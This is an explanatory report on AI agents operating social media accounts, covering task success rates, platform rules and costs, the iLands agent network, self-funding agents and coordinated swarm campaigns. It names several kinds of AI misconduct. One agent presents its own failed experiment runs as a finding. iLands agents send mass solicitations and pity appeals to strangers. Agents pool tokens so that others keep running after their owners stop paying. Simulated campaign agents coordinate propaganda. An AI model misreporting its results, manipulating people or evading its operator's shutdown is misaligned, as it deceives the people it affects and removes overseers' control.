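How often agents succeed at real work depends heavily on the task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents inside the company completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

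In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's internal figures to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do. By this analysis, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. Some of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold correction, the benchmark estimates would be three or four times too long. Naam is probably right that there is a gap, though it's smaller than the headline figures suggest.

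The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning studies and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. They did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran an experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

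Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The models tended to rely on their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. Agents with these tendencies may struggle to recover from errors, because an agent that overrates its own post has little reason to rewrite it.

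In April 2025, the nonprofit Sage started the AI Village, which gave several agents a computer each, a shared chat and a goal, and streamed the results. The first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money as possible for it, and the agents raised about $2,000 in roughly a month. Viewers could advise them in the chat then, so the total doesn't measure what the agents could have raised alone. The models were also much weaker than current ones. But the project showed early on that agents could keep up a public campaign for weeks, with modest results.

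### Why software results transfer only partly

METR points out that its original tasks are self-contained and can be scored by software, but most jobs involve other people and have less definite measures of success. Social platforms are an extreme case. No test shows whether a reply reassured a frightened resident. The reaction may come hours later, or never, and it depends on the time of day and the platform's ranking as well as the quality of the message. Some users also try to make the bot fail, as they did with Remoteli.io's, whereas a software task usually stays the same while the agent works on it.

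Other differences make a social bot's job easier. Most replies would take a person a minute or two, far below any current time horizon. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so it would not count a thousand replies as one long task either. An agent can therefore post plausible replies for a year without a long horizon. It does need a long horizon to win a sceptical community's trust over several months, because each conversation depends on earlier ones and an early mistake can spoil later work. The 27-hour figure is only weak evidence about that kind of task.

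A covert operator may also tolerate agent errors that would be unacceptable in a flood warning service like Peta Bencana. An influence campaign that loses one account in ten to clumsy posts can keep using the other nine.

### How closely model-run accounts resemble people

Researchers increasingly use agents to simulate social media users, which gives some evidence of how lifelike the agents' choices are. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, created 15,000 simulated X users to test ways of getting people to engage with reliable news. Each had a name, age, gender and level of education, and ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. At each of 20 steps, an agent received 40 real tweets and its memory of up to five earlier steps. It then decided in a single model run which tweets to like, repost or comment on, and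 whom to follow.

Some agents saw an ordinary feed, while others saw one with extra news posts.

| Feed | News interactions per step | Share of all interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 0.23 | 7.6% |
| Four news posts added | 0.36 | 12.0% |
| Two added, apparently from celebrities | 0.35 | 15.0% |
| Two added, in first and third place | 1.62 | 40.8% |

Moving two news posts to the top of the feed made the agents interact with news about seven times as often as when the posts were placed randomly. If deployed bots behave the same way, a platform can change what they do by reordering their feeds, without editing their instructions.

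Li and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment on people and found that adding news to the feed had an effect in the same direction and of similar size, relative to the amount of news added. This is encouraging but fairly loose support, because the human study measured news watching, while the simulation counted likes, comments, reposts and follows. The comparison covered only the feeds with added posts, so there is no human result to compare with the largest effect, which came from moving posts to the top. People also favour the top of a feed, but a small model that takes in 40 posts at once may do so much more strongly.

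The analysis left out 1,165 agents that never took any action. That makes sense in a study of engagement, but many real users read without ever posting, so the inactive agents may have been among the more realistic ones. The agents' memory held only the feeds they had seen and the actions they had taken. They had no likes or replies to learn from, so the simulation can't show whether agents adapt to an audience as people do.

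Li and colleagues also cite other research, with mixed results. In one study, agents with personal profiles reproduced 76% of experimental findings in marketing. Other work found that models' answers vary less than people's, and that simulated users remain "recognizably unhuman". Newer models may well be more convincing than GPT-4o-mini, but matching people on average is easier than matching their variety. A thousand agents could like news posts at the average human rate and still look strange as a group if real users included hundreds who ignored the news and a few who shared it all day.

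## How agents get accounts and act through them

To publish a reply on most platforms, an agent needs an account with permission to post.

### From decision to published reply

Suppose a resident tags the flood agent's account on X and writes that the water is up to their knees. The model produces a tool call like this one:

```
create_post
    text:      "Thank you. Which street are you on?"
    reply_to:  (the number of the resident's post)
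```

The agent's software checks the call before it sends anything. It confirms that the function exists and that the inputs have the right form, and it can enforce the operator's rules, such as a maximum number of replies a day. If the operator wants a person to approve replies, the software waits for that approval at this step. Once the software sends a reply, the operator can only delete it.

The software then sends X the text, along with the access keys X requires for both the developer's app and the account that will post. To get the account's key, a person logs in to X in a browser and agrees to let the app use the account. X's own connector for AI tools requires this login only once, and the software then renews the key automatically. The login applies to whichever account is open in the browser, so an owner who forgets to switch accounts could let the agent act under the owner's name.

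The key also limits what the agent can do. X offers apps three levels of permission: reading only, reading and writing, or reading, writing and private messages. The account holder must agree again to raise the level. Releasebot's *X Release Notes* records that in November 2026 X also added a read-only setting for its connector, which blocks posting even if the key allows it. This setting would suit an agent that only watches for floods.

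When the request arrives, X checks that the key includes permission to post and that the account is within its limits. The limits are 200 requests in 15 minutes and 300 in three hours, and the second includes reposts. X also checks whether the resident mentioned or quoted the agent's account. This resident did, so X publishes the reply. If the agent had found the post by searching, X would have rejected the reply unless the operator had an enterprise plan.

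X sends back the new post's number and text, according to its *Create or Edit Post*, and the software adds them to the model's working text. The agent needs the number to delete the reply later. If X refuses the request, the agent gets an error message. According to Releasebot, these messages have included the missing permission or the time until the agent may try again since December 2026. This helps the model distinguish a temporary limit from a prohibition. A lost response is harder to deal with because, if the connection fails just after the reply goes up, the agent can't tell whether it posted anything and may post the same reply twice.

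X charges $0.010 for a reply to someone who summoned the account, $0.015 for an ordinary post and $0.20 for a post with a link. A flood warning therefore costs about 13 times as much if it links to the flood map. X's published limits allow one account 2,400 posts a day, which would cost $36 without links or $480 with them. That is enough in a normal week, but a single account would have needed over eight days to answer all 20,000 posts from the first week of the Jakarta floods.

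### Posting through a browser

An agent that reads a platform through a browser can also post through one. Anthropic released an early version of this capability, called "computer use", for testing in October 2024. It let Claude move a cursor and click buttons based on screenshots, according to Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*.

To send the same reply, a browser agent takes a screenshot, finds the reply box and clicks on it. It takes another screenshot to check that the box has opened, types the text, clicks the button and checks whether the reply appeared. The model has to run again after almost every step, whereas the API needs a single tool call. Using the browser is therefore slower and takes more tokens, but the operator pays X nothing for the post.

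An agent using its owner's logged-in browser can also do nearly everything the owner can, including reading private messages, whereas an operator can restrict an API key to reading and posting. A prompt injection can therefore do more damage through a browser session.

An agent using a platform's API can do only what the platform allows. When X removed likes from its ordinary API plans in April 2026, agents on those plans could no longer like posts through the API. A browser agent can still click the like button without API access, but X forbids this, and under its *Automation rules*, updated the same month, scripting the website may lead to permanent suspension. Some site owners have gone to court over browser agents.

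Agents have become far better at operating computers. The best-known test is OSWorld, in which an agent completes tasks in a real desktop environment, including a web browser. When researchers released it in 2024, the best agent completed about 12% of the tasks and people about 72%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 61% on a revised version in September 2025, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI passed the human score in early 2026.

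Clicking the right buttons is therefore no longer much of an obstacle, but OSWorld measures little else that a social bot needs to do. Many of its tasks involve office programs, and nobody is trying to keep the agent out. VisualWebArena, which tests agents on copies of websites, comes closer to social media because one of the sites is a Reddit-style forum, but the forum has no live users to reply to the agent or report it. Xue and colleagues note that tests like these give agents explicit guidance, whereas on social media agents have to find what is relevant among many irrelevant posts. Their benchmark, SoMe, covers that problem but doesn't let agents post. None of the three measures whether an agent can keep a real account in good standing for months.

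### What the platforms allow

X restricts automated replies more tightly than automated posts. An account may post news, weather or disaster alerts, and X's *Restricted use cases* cites flooding in Jakarta as a case where X's data saved lives. X forbids automated replies based on keyword searches alone. The recipient must have asked for contact or clearly shown that they want it, and must have an easy way to opt out.

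Peta Bencana's old script would probably satisfy this rule, because it answered only people who addressed its account. The flood agent would break the rule if it replied to the resident who described knee-deep water without tagging anyone, even though finding that resident was the main advantage of using an agent. X also requires prior written approval for any bot that uses AI to write its replies, so the flood agent would need permission even to answer people who tagged it.

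X requires automated accounts that use its API to carry an "Automated" label, name their operator in the profile and link to an account that a person manages. Operators have to switch on the label themselves, so it mainly identifies bots whose operators are willing to disclose them. The API also has a setting that marks a post as containing AI-generated media, but no equivalent for AI-written text.

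X has tightened API access in stages. According to its Japanese changelog (*変更履歴*), free API accounts lost likes and follows in August 2025. X restricted replies on 23 February 2026, and on 20 April it removed likes, follows and quote-posts from all plans that developers can buy without a sales contract. The same day, it raised the price of a post with a link to $0.20, compared with $0.01 for any post in its October 2025 pilot. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that the reply restriction exempts "Public Utility" apps and enterprise customers. An official flood service might qualify for the "Public Utility" exemption, but a volunteer who built the same agent probably wouldn't.

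Reddit's main change was to label permitted automated accounts "[App]". Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced the label on 25 March 2026 in a post that PPC Land (2026) quotes under the title "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". Reddit already labelled what apps posted through its developer platform. From 31 March the label also appeared on account profiles, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy* requires developers to get explicit approval before they use the API.

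The entries below give the 2026 rules for X and Reddit and the 2025 rules for the other four platforms. The 2025 rules may have changed since, especially the numerical limits.

| Platform | Automated accounts | Label | Automated replies | Limits and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (April 2026) | Yes, through the API only | Yes, plus the operator's name and a link to a human-managed account | Only to people who opted in; on ordinary API plans, only if the author mentioned or quoted the account; AI replies need approval | 300 posts in 3 hours; $0.010 to $0.20 each |
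| Reddit (March 2026) | Yes, with approval | "[App]" | No spam; each community can add its own rules | 100 API queries a minute on free access; public API closes in March 2027 |
| Meta (2025) | For business pages and professional accounts, through official APIs | No general bot label; disclosure in chats where the law requires it | To comments on the account's own posts; to private messages, normally within 24 hours | Daily cap on Instagram posts; free |
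| Bluesky (2025) | Yes | Optional | Only to people who tagged the bot | About 1,660 new posts an hour and 11,660 a day; free |
| Mastodon (2025) | Each server decides | A profile setting, which some servers make compulsory | Each server decides | 300 requests in 5 minutes by default; free |
| Discord (2025) | Yes, as separate bot accounts; no automation of personal accounts | Automatic | In servers where an administrator has installed the bot | 50 requests a second; free |

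The platforms differ most in whose consent a bot needs. On X and Bluesky, the person receiving a reply has to invite it. A Discord administrator can admit a bot for everyone in a server, so a neighbourhood group could install the flood agent once and let it answer any member without a separate invitation. Discord itself labels the bot, so members still know they are talking to software.

### Why accounts are scarcer than text

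A language model can write a thousand replies in minutes for very little money, but a thousand accounts are much harder to get and keep. Platforms commonly ask new users for an email address and sometimes a phone number, and X's *Developer account support* says that applicants for API access may need to verify both first. Discord requires extra verification once a bot has joined 100 servers.

An account's age and history are also valuable. Many Reddit communities hold back posts from new accounts or accounts with few upvotes, and on any platform a new account starts with no followers. An agent can't quickly produce years of ordinary activity, so old accounts have resale value. IntelEye, the Israeli company behind one of the 2026 campaigns, used purchased ones. A check at sign-up doesn't protect against an account being sold years later.

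An operator also has to replace accounts that the platform suspends. If a platform suspends a fraction $s$ of an operator's accounts each day, the share left after $n$ days is

$$(1-s)^n$$

If a platform suspends 5% of a campaign's accounts each day, about half remain after two weeks. To keep 1,000 accounts running, the operator would need 50 new ones every day, each without followers or history. Suspensions can therefore make a campaign expensive even if the platform never catches all the accounts at once.

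A developer can create one kind of bot account on X with a single API request, according to X's *Manage bot accounts with the Chat API*. The account has no password or login, and its label gives the owner's username. Each project gets one such account by default, and the developer can disable it at any time by revoking its key. The bot can use private messages and read posts, but it can't publish posts. Social Media Today describes an example of the intended use, a coffee shop's bot that takes orders in chat.

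### How well the barriers hold

Sign-up and suspension systems catch some accounts quickly. X suspended nearly half of the accounts that Alizadeh and colleagues created for their experiment, even though people posted the tweets by hand. X caught that many in a small set, so running hundreds of fake personas is probably difficult too. Yet the Iranian campaign of 2026 kept enough fake accounts running to build a large following.

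Platforms prefer to publish the number of accounts they remove. In April 2026 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said that X was suspending 208 bots a minute, according to Roboin's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026). At that rate, X would suspend about 300,000 a day. Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026) reports that Reddit removes an average of 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day. These figures imply weak barriers at sign-up. If the number of such accounts on Reddit is roughly steady, about 100,000 new ones must be getting in every day.

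Restricting the API did not end automated replies on X either. When the February limits came in, PiunikaWeb predicted that scripts for mass-producing AI replies would "completely fail". In July, Search Engine Journal reported that X had found and removed another 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate replies. Some may have been posting through the website, where the API limits don't apply. The February change probably made automated replies less convenient and more likely to get an operator's account removed.

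Stricter enforcement also catches people who say they did nothing wrong. PiunikaWeb collected complaints from X users about vague suspension notices and instant rejections of their appeals, including one from the owner of an account with 249,000 followers that had been suspended for over four months. Some of these users may well have broken the rules, and X has published no error rate that would show how many.

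Operators of honest bots may also lose their accounts. In February, Social Media Today quoted Bier's warning that X would probably suspend an account and all its associated accounts "if a human is not tapping on the screen". Taken literally, this would include the labelled bots that X's written rules permit. Those rules also require a bot to link to an account that a person manages, so X could easily identify that account and suspend it too. A covert operator with hundreds of accounts can continue after losing some of them, but Peta Bencana would lose the one account that people in Jakarta know to tag during a flood.

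If an account shows signs of automation, such as unusually fast posting, Reddit can require its owner to confirm that a person is there, and it restricts accounts that fail. The owner can use a passkey, which is a login stored on a device, or a biometric service such as Face ID or World ID. Reddit says it doesn't need to know who the person is. This check is less drastic than suspension and lets a wrongly suspected user regain full access. It works best against someone running thousands of accounts, who would have to get a person to respond for each one that Reddit flagged. It is much less useful for detecting a single account that a person owns and an agent runs, because the owner can pass the check without having read any of the posts.

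## What agents cost to run and whether they can pay for themselves

The operator usually pays for each reply the flood agent writes, and can stop the agent by ending the payments. If the agent earned enough to cover its own bills, the operator would lose this means of control. In 2026 several people tried to build agents that could pay for themselves.

### The monthly bill

The monthly cost of running a group of social bots is roughly

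$$C = A \times n \times (k \times p + f) + H$$

where $A$ is the number of accounts, $n$ is the number of actions each one takes in a month, $k$ is the number of tokens per action, $p$ is the price of a token, $f$ is the platform's fee per action and $H$ is the cost of hosting, meaning the servers that run the agents' software.

An agent uses most of its tokens on reading. To write a 20-word reply, the model may read thousands of tokens of instructions, notes and other people's posts, and the operator pays for all of them. If the agent searches the web first, the model runs several times and the operator pays for much of the same text again, often at a discount.

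The table assumes that 1,000 accounts each publish 20 posts a day on X, or 600,000 in a 30-day month, and that each post takes 10,000 tokens. It also assumes that a million tokens cost $0.50 with a cheap hosted model, which runs on its developer's servers, and $0.10 with a small open-weight model, including the rented hardware to run it. These figures and the hosting cost are round numbers for illustration. The platform fee is based on X's published prices, which come to $0.015 for each post without a link, plus $0.025 to read five other posts first.

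| Monthly cost | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Model (6 billion tokens) | $3,000 | $600 |
| X's fees (600,000 actions at $0.04) | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Hosting | $200 | $200 |
| Total | $27,200 | $24,800 |
| Total per account | $27.20 | $24.80 |

X's fees are by far the largest cost, so switching to a model that costs a fifth as much reduces the total by only 9%. Most of the fees are for reading posts. The accounts would read 3 million a month, exactly X's cap for pay-per-use customers. They could reduce the reading fees by all reading the same posts, since X normally charges for each post only once a day.

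An operator who breaks X's rules and posts through a browser pays no fees but uses more tokens. At five times the tokens, the same 600,000 posts would cost about $15,200 with the hosted model and $3,200 with the open-weight one, so a cheap model saves this operator much more than one who follows the rules. The formula leaves out the cost of replacing suspended accounts. Replacing 50 a day at $2 each would cost $3,000 a month and nearly double the open-weight bill.

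Human approval would cost more than any of these models. Checking 600,000 posts at ten seconds each and $15 an hour would cost $25,000, about as much as everything else in the table and nearly eight times the cheapest browser bill. This gives operators a strong financial reason to drop the approval step.

Ending payment stops an agent once its credit runs out, because the developer's servers then reject its requests and the software can't choose another action without a model. But an agent with a month's credit left could go on posting false flood warnings for weeks, so in an emergency the operator should revoke its access keys instead. Ending payment barely affects an agent whose open-weight model runs on somebody's own computer, where the only continuing costs are electricity and an internet connection.

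### iLands

iLands gives its agents a share of the responsibility for paying these bills. It is an agent host, a service that runs agents for many operators, and a start-up called PawLogic launched it in late July 2026. According to newmoney's *Όταν η AI γίνεται επιχειρηματίας*, a Greek summary of a report in Nature, users can give an agent a name, an avatar, goals and a personality without programming anything. The agents run on models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

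PawLogic's announcement, *iLands launches* (2026), describes agents that keep their memories and earnings from day to day, work for people or for each other, and can turn work down. Agents spend an internal currency on reasoning, communicating and using tools. iLands calls this currency tokens, but they are different from the text tokens that model companies bill for. An agent that runs out becomes dormant but keeps its history and possessions.

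In a post that Smith (2026) reproduced, PawLogic's founder, Kaixin Tang, wrote that about 1,000 iLands tokens pay for $1 of computing and that a new agent starts with between 3,000 and 10,000. Tang reported that the 27,000 agents then on iLands were spending an average of 230 tokens a day, or about $7 a month each, and that only 173 were dormant. The others may not have been earning money, because iLands was only weeks old and an agent's starting tokens last between 13 and 43 days at the average rate. Tang also wrote that the company was covering much of the cost.

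iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* reports 77,508 active agents, 5,210 agents that had acted on X, and 3,297,065 items of agent-made content by 23 October 2026. "Active" includes agents in a low-power mode, and a single profile update counts as acting on X. The content figure is the sum of two counters that iLands acknowledges may overlap. The number of active agents seems to have stopped growing, since Mint (2026) found that iLands was displaying more than 81,000 on 25 September.

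### The emails

In September 2026, journalists and researchers began to complain about emails from iLands agents. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), the freelance journalist Ernie Smith wrote that he got more than a dozen in three days from agents offering to do research for around $25. One agent pointed out that a poem on Smith's website repeated a myth about the origin of the 404 error, then advertised its services as a researcher of internet history.

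Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies AI consciousness, said he received about 40 emails in a week, according to *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026). Nearly all began by mentioning his research, and most asked for money, either as a donation or as payment for work. Koebler's newsroom received offers to check an article for $20 and to describe what was visible on street-view maps.

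Some approaches were more careful. Mint reports that Adrian Barnett, a statistician in Australia, received an email requesting data on possibly fraudulent research papers. The sender identified itself as an AI agent and promised not to share the data, but Barnett declined because the data was sensitive and might end up anywhere. Other approaches appealed to pity. An email offered the AI researcher Toby Walsh a $20 portrait and described the payment as vital to the agent's survival. According to menow.fr's *À court de tokens, des intelligences artificielles commencent à demander du travail*, one agent used an AI-generated picture of a child.

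Tang apologised to Sebo and wrote that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails". This is the company's account of its own review, and recipients couldn't check it from the emails. It may well be that nobody at PawLogic told the agents to write to philosophers. Lijin Chen, PawLogic's other founder, said the company hadn't expected agents to seek research partners. But PawLogic had made agents dependent on a currency that runs out, let them earn more of it, and provided the email service they used. With that set-up, an agent could start emailing strangers for work without being specifically told to.

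The emails also show why a limit on each agent isn't enough. If 40 agents each send Sebo one polite message, none of them has behaved much like a spammer, but Sebo still has 40 messages to deal with. Only the host can see all the messages and block any more.

PawLogic responded by adding an unsubscribe option, which Koebler confirmed let people opt out of a single email or all iLands emails. In mid-September, Tang said the company was still reviewing rate limits, controls to stop further contact and ways to keep several agents from approaching the same person. Chen later described anti-spam filters and platform rules, and Tang said agents could report one another. The company admitted it couldn't guarantee that agents would never behave maliciously, especially if people directed them to.

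### Whether iLands agents earned their keep

The agents mostly did not pay for themselves. Tang told Nature that people had bought about 80% of the tokens so far, newmoney reports. At most about a fifth therefore came from the agents' own work, and the share is probably much lower, because the remaining tokens may include the free starting tokens, and payments between agents add no new ones. PawLogic was also subsidising the computing, so even an agent that covered its iLands bill might not have covered the full cost of running it.

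iLands' website advertises a few successes. One agent licensed two songs for $100, another won a $105 contract to make a business easier to find online, and two earned $25 each, for a history of a railway tunnel and a bass line. A fifth sold a game adventure for $20. These five sales total $275. If the average agent still spent 230 iLands tokens a day, 77,508 agents would use about $18,000 of computing daily. The website shows only selected examples, so total earnings must be higher, but they would have to be enormously higher to pay for the network.

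The target is much easier for a single agent to reach. At $7 a month, one $25 job would cover more than three months if all the money went towards tokens. An agent could manage that with occasional luck, without being a good freelancer. Some buyers may also be paying more for the novelty of hiring an AI agent than for the work. Two of the agents that iLands features got attention by writing to the philosophers Henry Shevlin and Toby Ord, and fewer people are likely to pay for the novelty once thousands of agents are asking.

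An agent goes dormant when it runs out of tokens, but its owner can't always rely on this to stop it, because other agents can donate theirs. PawLogic's announcement describes a group called Sanctuary, whose members pooled tokens to rescue agents close to dormancy. When iLands limited daily transfers, Sanctuary began recording debts to settle later. The website describes it as a network for "abandoned" agents. If its rescues work as described, an agent could keep running after its owner stopped paying for it, although PawLogic could still shut it down.

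### Other agents that tried to earn money

Agents outside iLands have done no better. Koebler (2026), in *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet*, describes an agent called Kudzu that emailed the news site 404 Media in August 2026. Kudzu ran on a laptop, and its creator had told it to earn money. The creator spent $147.17 on computing, and Kudzu earned nothing. In the email, Kudzu attributed this to a lack of demand, saying it could do nothing that "better-distributed software doesn't already do for free".

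The agent Kai started with a server, about $10 in cryptocurrency and an instruction to cover its own model and server costs or eventually shut down. Kai's post, *Day 12 as an Autonomous AI Agent* (kai-agent-free, 2026), reported no revenue after 12 days. Another agent, Colony-0, reported in *I'm an AI agent trying to earn $100 in Bitcoin* that it had earned 49 satoshis, tiny fractions of a bitcoin, in 72 hours. The post valued them at about $0.03, but at the exchange rate it gave elsewhere they were worth less than $0.02.

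The agents wrote these accounts partly to attract attention, so the details may be wrong, but they suggest two separate obstacles. Kudzu's is that customers can usually get what a language model can produce from a chatbot for almost nothing. The other is that an agent may not get paid even when it does the work. Trends.vc's *How AI Became Worth Less Than The Workers It Replaced* describes an operator who signed an agent up to seven job boards for AI agents. On the first, the agent completed 192 tasks and the board marked all of them as awarded, but by morning the operator had no money to spend. On the second, the agent claimed seven jobs at $5 each, and none had paid by the end of the night.

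Terminal of Truths was far more successful on paper, but its wealth came from cryptocurrency speculators, and that seems hard for other agents to copy as a business. Agents that make money through fraud would have good reason not to publish their accounts, so the public record probably covers honest agents better than dishonest ones. A covert influence campaign doesn't need to earn anything as long as a government or client considers it worth the cost.

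### What an agent with its own money would still need

*AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) includes an email from an agent that said it had a server, a wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to turn that into $10. The rules barred it from using its operator's identity, forging documents or defeating identity checks. Under rules like these, even an agent with plenty of money would have trouble staying online, because it would still need a payment method, a server, a model and accounts.

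Banks normally require account holders to be verified people or companies, so cryptocurrency is the obvious way for an agent to pay. Anyone who has a wallet's secret key can spend from it, and the agent's software can hold the key. But whoever controls the server can copy the key and take the money, and a stranger might use prompt injection to get the agent to send them the money.

Some hosting companies accept cryptocurrency, but they can shut down a server no matter who pays for it. The developer of a hosted model can also close the agent's account. An agent can avoid this by using an open-weight model, but it then has to rent more powerful hardware or pay another company to run the model. An agent that pays its own bills is harder for its operator to stop, but its suppliers can still stop it if they know what it is doing and want to intervene.

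Usable accounts may be the hardest of the four to buy. Colony-0 tried more than 20 platforms and got into five. Its report lists obstacles including bot detection on X and a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software, on the programming site GitLab. An agent with money could pay someone to open accounts for it, but that person could later close them or keep the money without opening any.

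## How many agents coordinate

An operator who gets hundreds of accounts past a platform's checks still has to coordinate them. Ten flood agents that all answer the same resident would be more annoying than one, and a thousand fake supporters who all post the same sentence would be easy to detect.

### What makes a group of agents a swarm

Schroeder and colleagues, whose paper appeared in Science in January 2026, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

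1. They keep lasting identities and memories.
2. They work towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content.
3. They adapt in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and people's responses.
4. They need very little human oversight.
5. They can operate on several platforms.

Fox8 had only some of these properties. Its accounts had lasting identities and promoted the same websites, but they followed a nearly fixed routine. Moltbook's agents read and answer one another but have no shared objective, so they are not a swarm either. A swarm could also be harmless. For example, ten flood agents would have most of the five properties if they divided Jakarta between them, remembered which residents had sent reliable reports and moved to wherever the water was rising.

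Schroeder and colleagues worry most about false consensus. People often judge a claim partly by how many others seem to believe it, which is reasonable if those others made up their own minds. With a swarm, one operator can supply hundreds of voices that sound independent.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a paper about risks in Africa, sorts AI influence operations into four levels.

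| Level | What the AI does | How much people direct it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI-assisted content | Writes, translates, summarises or varies messages | People run the campaign |
| 2. Coordinated personas | Gives many accounts distinct identities and compatible messages | People direct most of what the accounts do |
| 3. Adaptive campaign | Responds to engagement, changes messages or targets, and coordinates across accounts | People supervise less |
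| 4. Campaign that revises its own aims | Also changes intermediate objectives and reassigns tasks | The agents sustain the campaign themselves |

By this definition, a large volume of AI-written propaganda is not a swarm, and neither is a group of accounts that repost messages from a central source on a fixed schedule. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues call level 4 speculative, and they found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect campaigns that combine people and AI to come first, with people providing local languages, trusted accounts and judgement, and AI producing content in bulk.

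Even at level 4, the agents revise only intermediate objectives, such as which community to approach next, so a person could still have set the overall aim. Another weakness of the ladder is that coordination and autonomy rise together from level to level, though they don't have to. The paper partly acknowledges this when it warns against confusing the two. For example, a simple script can coordinate a thousand accounts without supervision, while people can closely supervise a well-staffed campaign that adapts every hour.

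### Command, shared memory and watching teammates

Suppose Peta Bencana ran ten flood agents. Under central command, a coordinating program or another agent would assign each one a district and tell it when to move. The coordination is easy to trace afterwards because the coordinator's log shows which agent got which instruction. The operator also has one obvious place to intervene, but a mistake by the coordinator can send all ten agents to the wrong place.

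The agents could instead share a memory, such as a file that all ten can read and edit. When one agent answers a resident, it notes this in the file and the others move on to someone else, so nobody has to give orders. However, a false report or an injected instruction that one agent copies into the file can mislead all of them.

In the simplest method, each agent has a list of the other accounts and reads their public posts, so if one agent warns about a street, another can repost the warning. The platform delivers the information, so there are no private messages for an investigator to find. There is also no coordinator to switch off, so the operator must stop the agents one by one or revoke all their keys.

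Private conversation between every pair of agents gets expensive quickly. Among $n$ agents, the number of pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

which is 45 for ten agents and 499,500 for a thousand. With a coordinator or a shared file, a thousand agents need only a thousand connections. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to combine methods, with agents adapting locally and synchronising with a central node from time to time.

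Agents can coordinate to some extent without talking to each other. Riedl (2026), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of agents play a guessing game without direct communication. Groups with no special instructions showed little alignment between agents. GPT-4.1, Gemini and a large Llama model coordinated strongly when told to think about what the other agents might do, but a small Llama model largely failed to coordinate even then.

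Group size also affects whether agents can agree. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* describes an experiment that tested how large a group could get before agreement failed. The limit was around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents agreed even in a group of 1,000, the largest tested. More capable models generally did better, and all of these models are now old, so current limits are probably higher. But running a campaign is harder than agreeing, because agents also have to divide up the work and avoid sounding alike.

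### The Southern California experiment

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of how campaign agents coordinate. The team, led from the University of Southern California, built a simulated social network modelled on X, with 50 agents running on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were campaign agents, and the other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles drawn from real Twitter users during the 2020 US election. Half of these ordinary users leaned towards the campaign's message and half against it.

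The campaign agents had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The candidate was fictitious, according to the university's account, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026).

Each run lasted 50 rounds. In every round, an agent received up to 100 posts, half from accounts it followed and half chosen at random from other accounts, and it could post, comment, re-share, follow someone or stay silent. Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that a random number generator governed which actions an agent took, while the model supplied the content. The agents therefore had less choice over their actions than the word "autonomous" suggests.

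The researchers compared three conditions, with ten runs of each:

- **Goal only:** The campaign agents knew what to promote but not who else was promoting it.
- **Known teammates:** Each also had a list of the other nine.
- **Planning sessions:** They had the list, and every five rounds they also met in a private channel. They reviewed how their posts had performed, and each made three recommendations. A separate coordinating agent counted these and sent everyone the five most popular, so the "vote" was a tally of suggestions.

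In the table, a link means that one campaign agent had commented on or re-shared another's posts. Ten agents have 90 possible links, counting each direction separately.

| Measure | Goal only | Known teammates | Planning sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' re-shares that went to one another | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Share of possible links that existed | 75% | 90% | 87% |
| Similarity of campaign agents' posts (1 = same meaning) | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
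| Overlap in the posts they re-shared (1 = identical) | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Agents that knew their teammates' identities coordinated nearly as well as agents that planned together. They copied whatever seemed to be working. One agent explained that it re-shared a post because it "has already gained engagement from several teammates". Orlando and colleagues conclude that large-scale coordination may not need a central planner. This matters because giving agents a list of teammates is much easier than setting up a chain of command.

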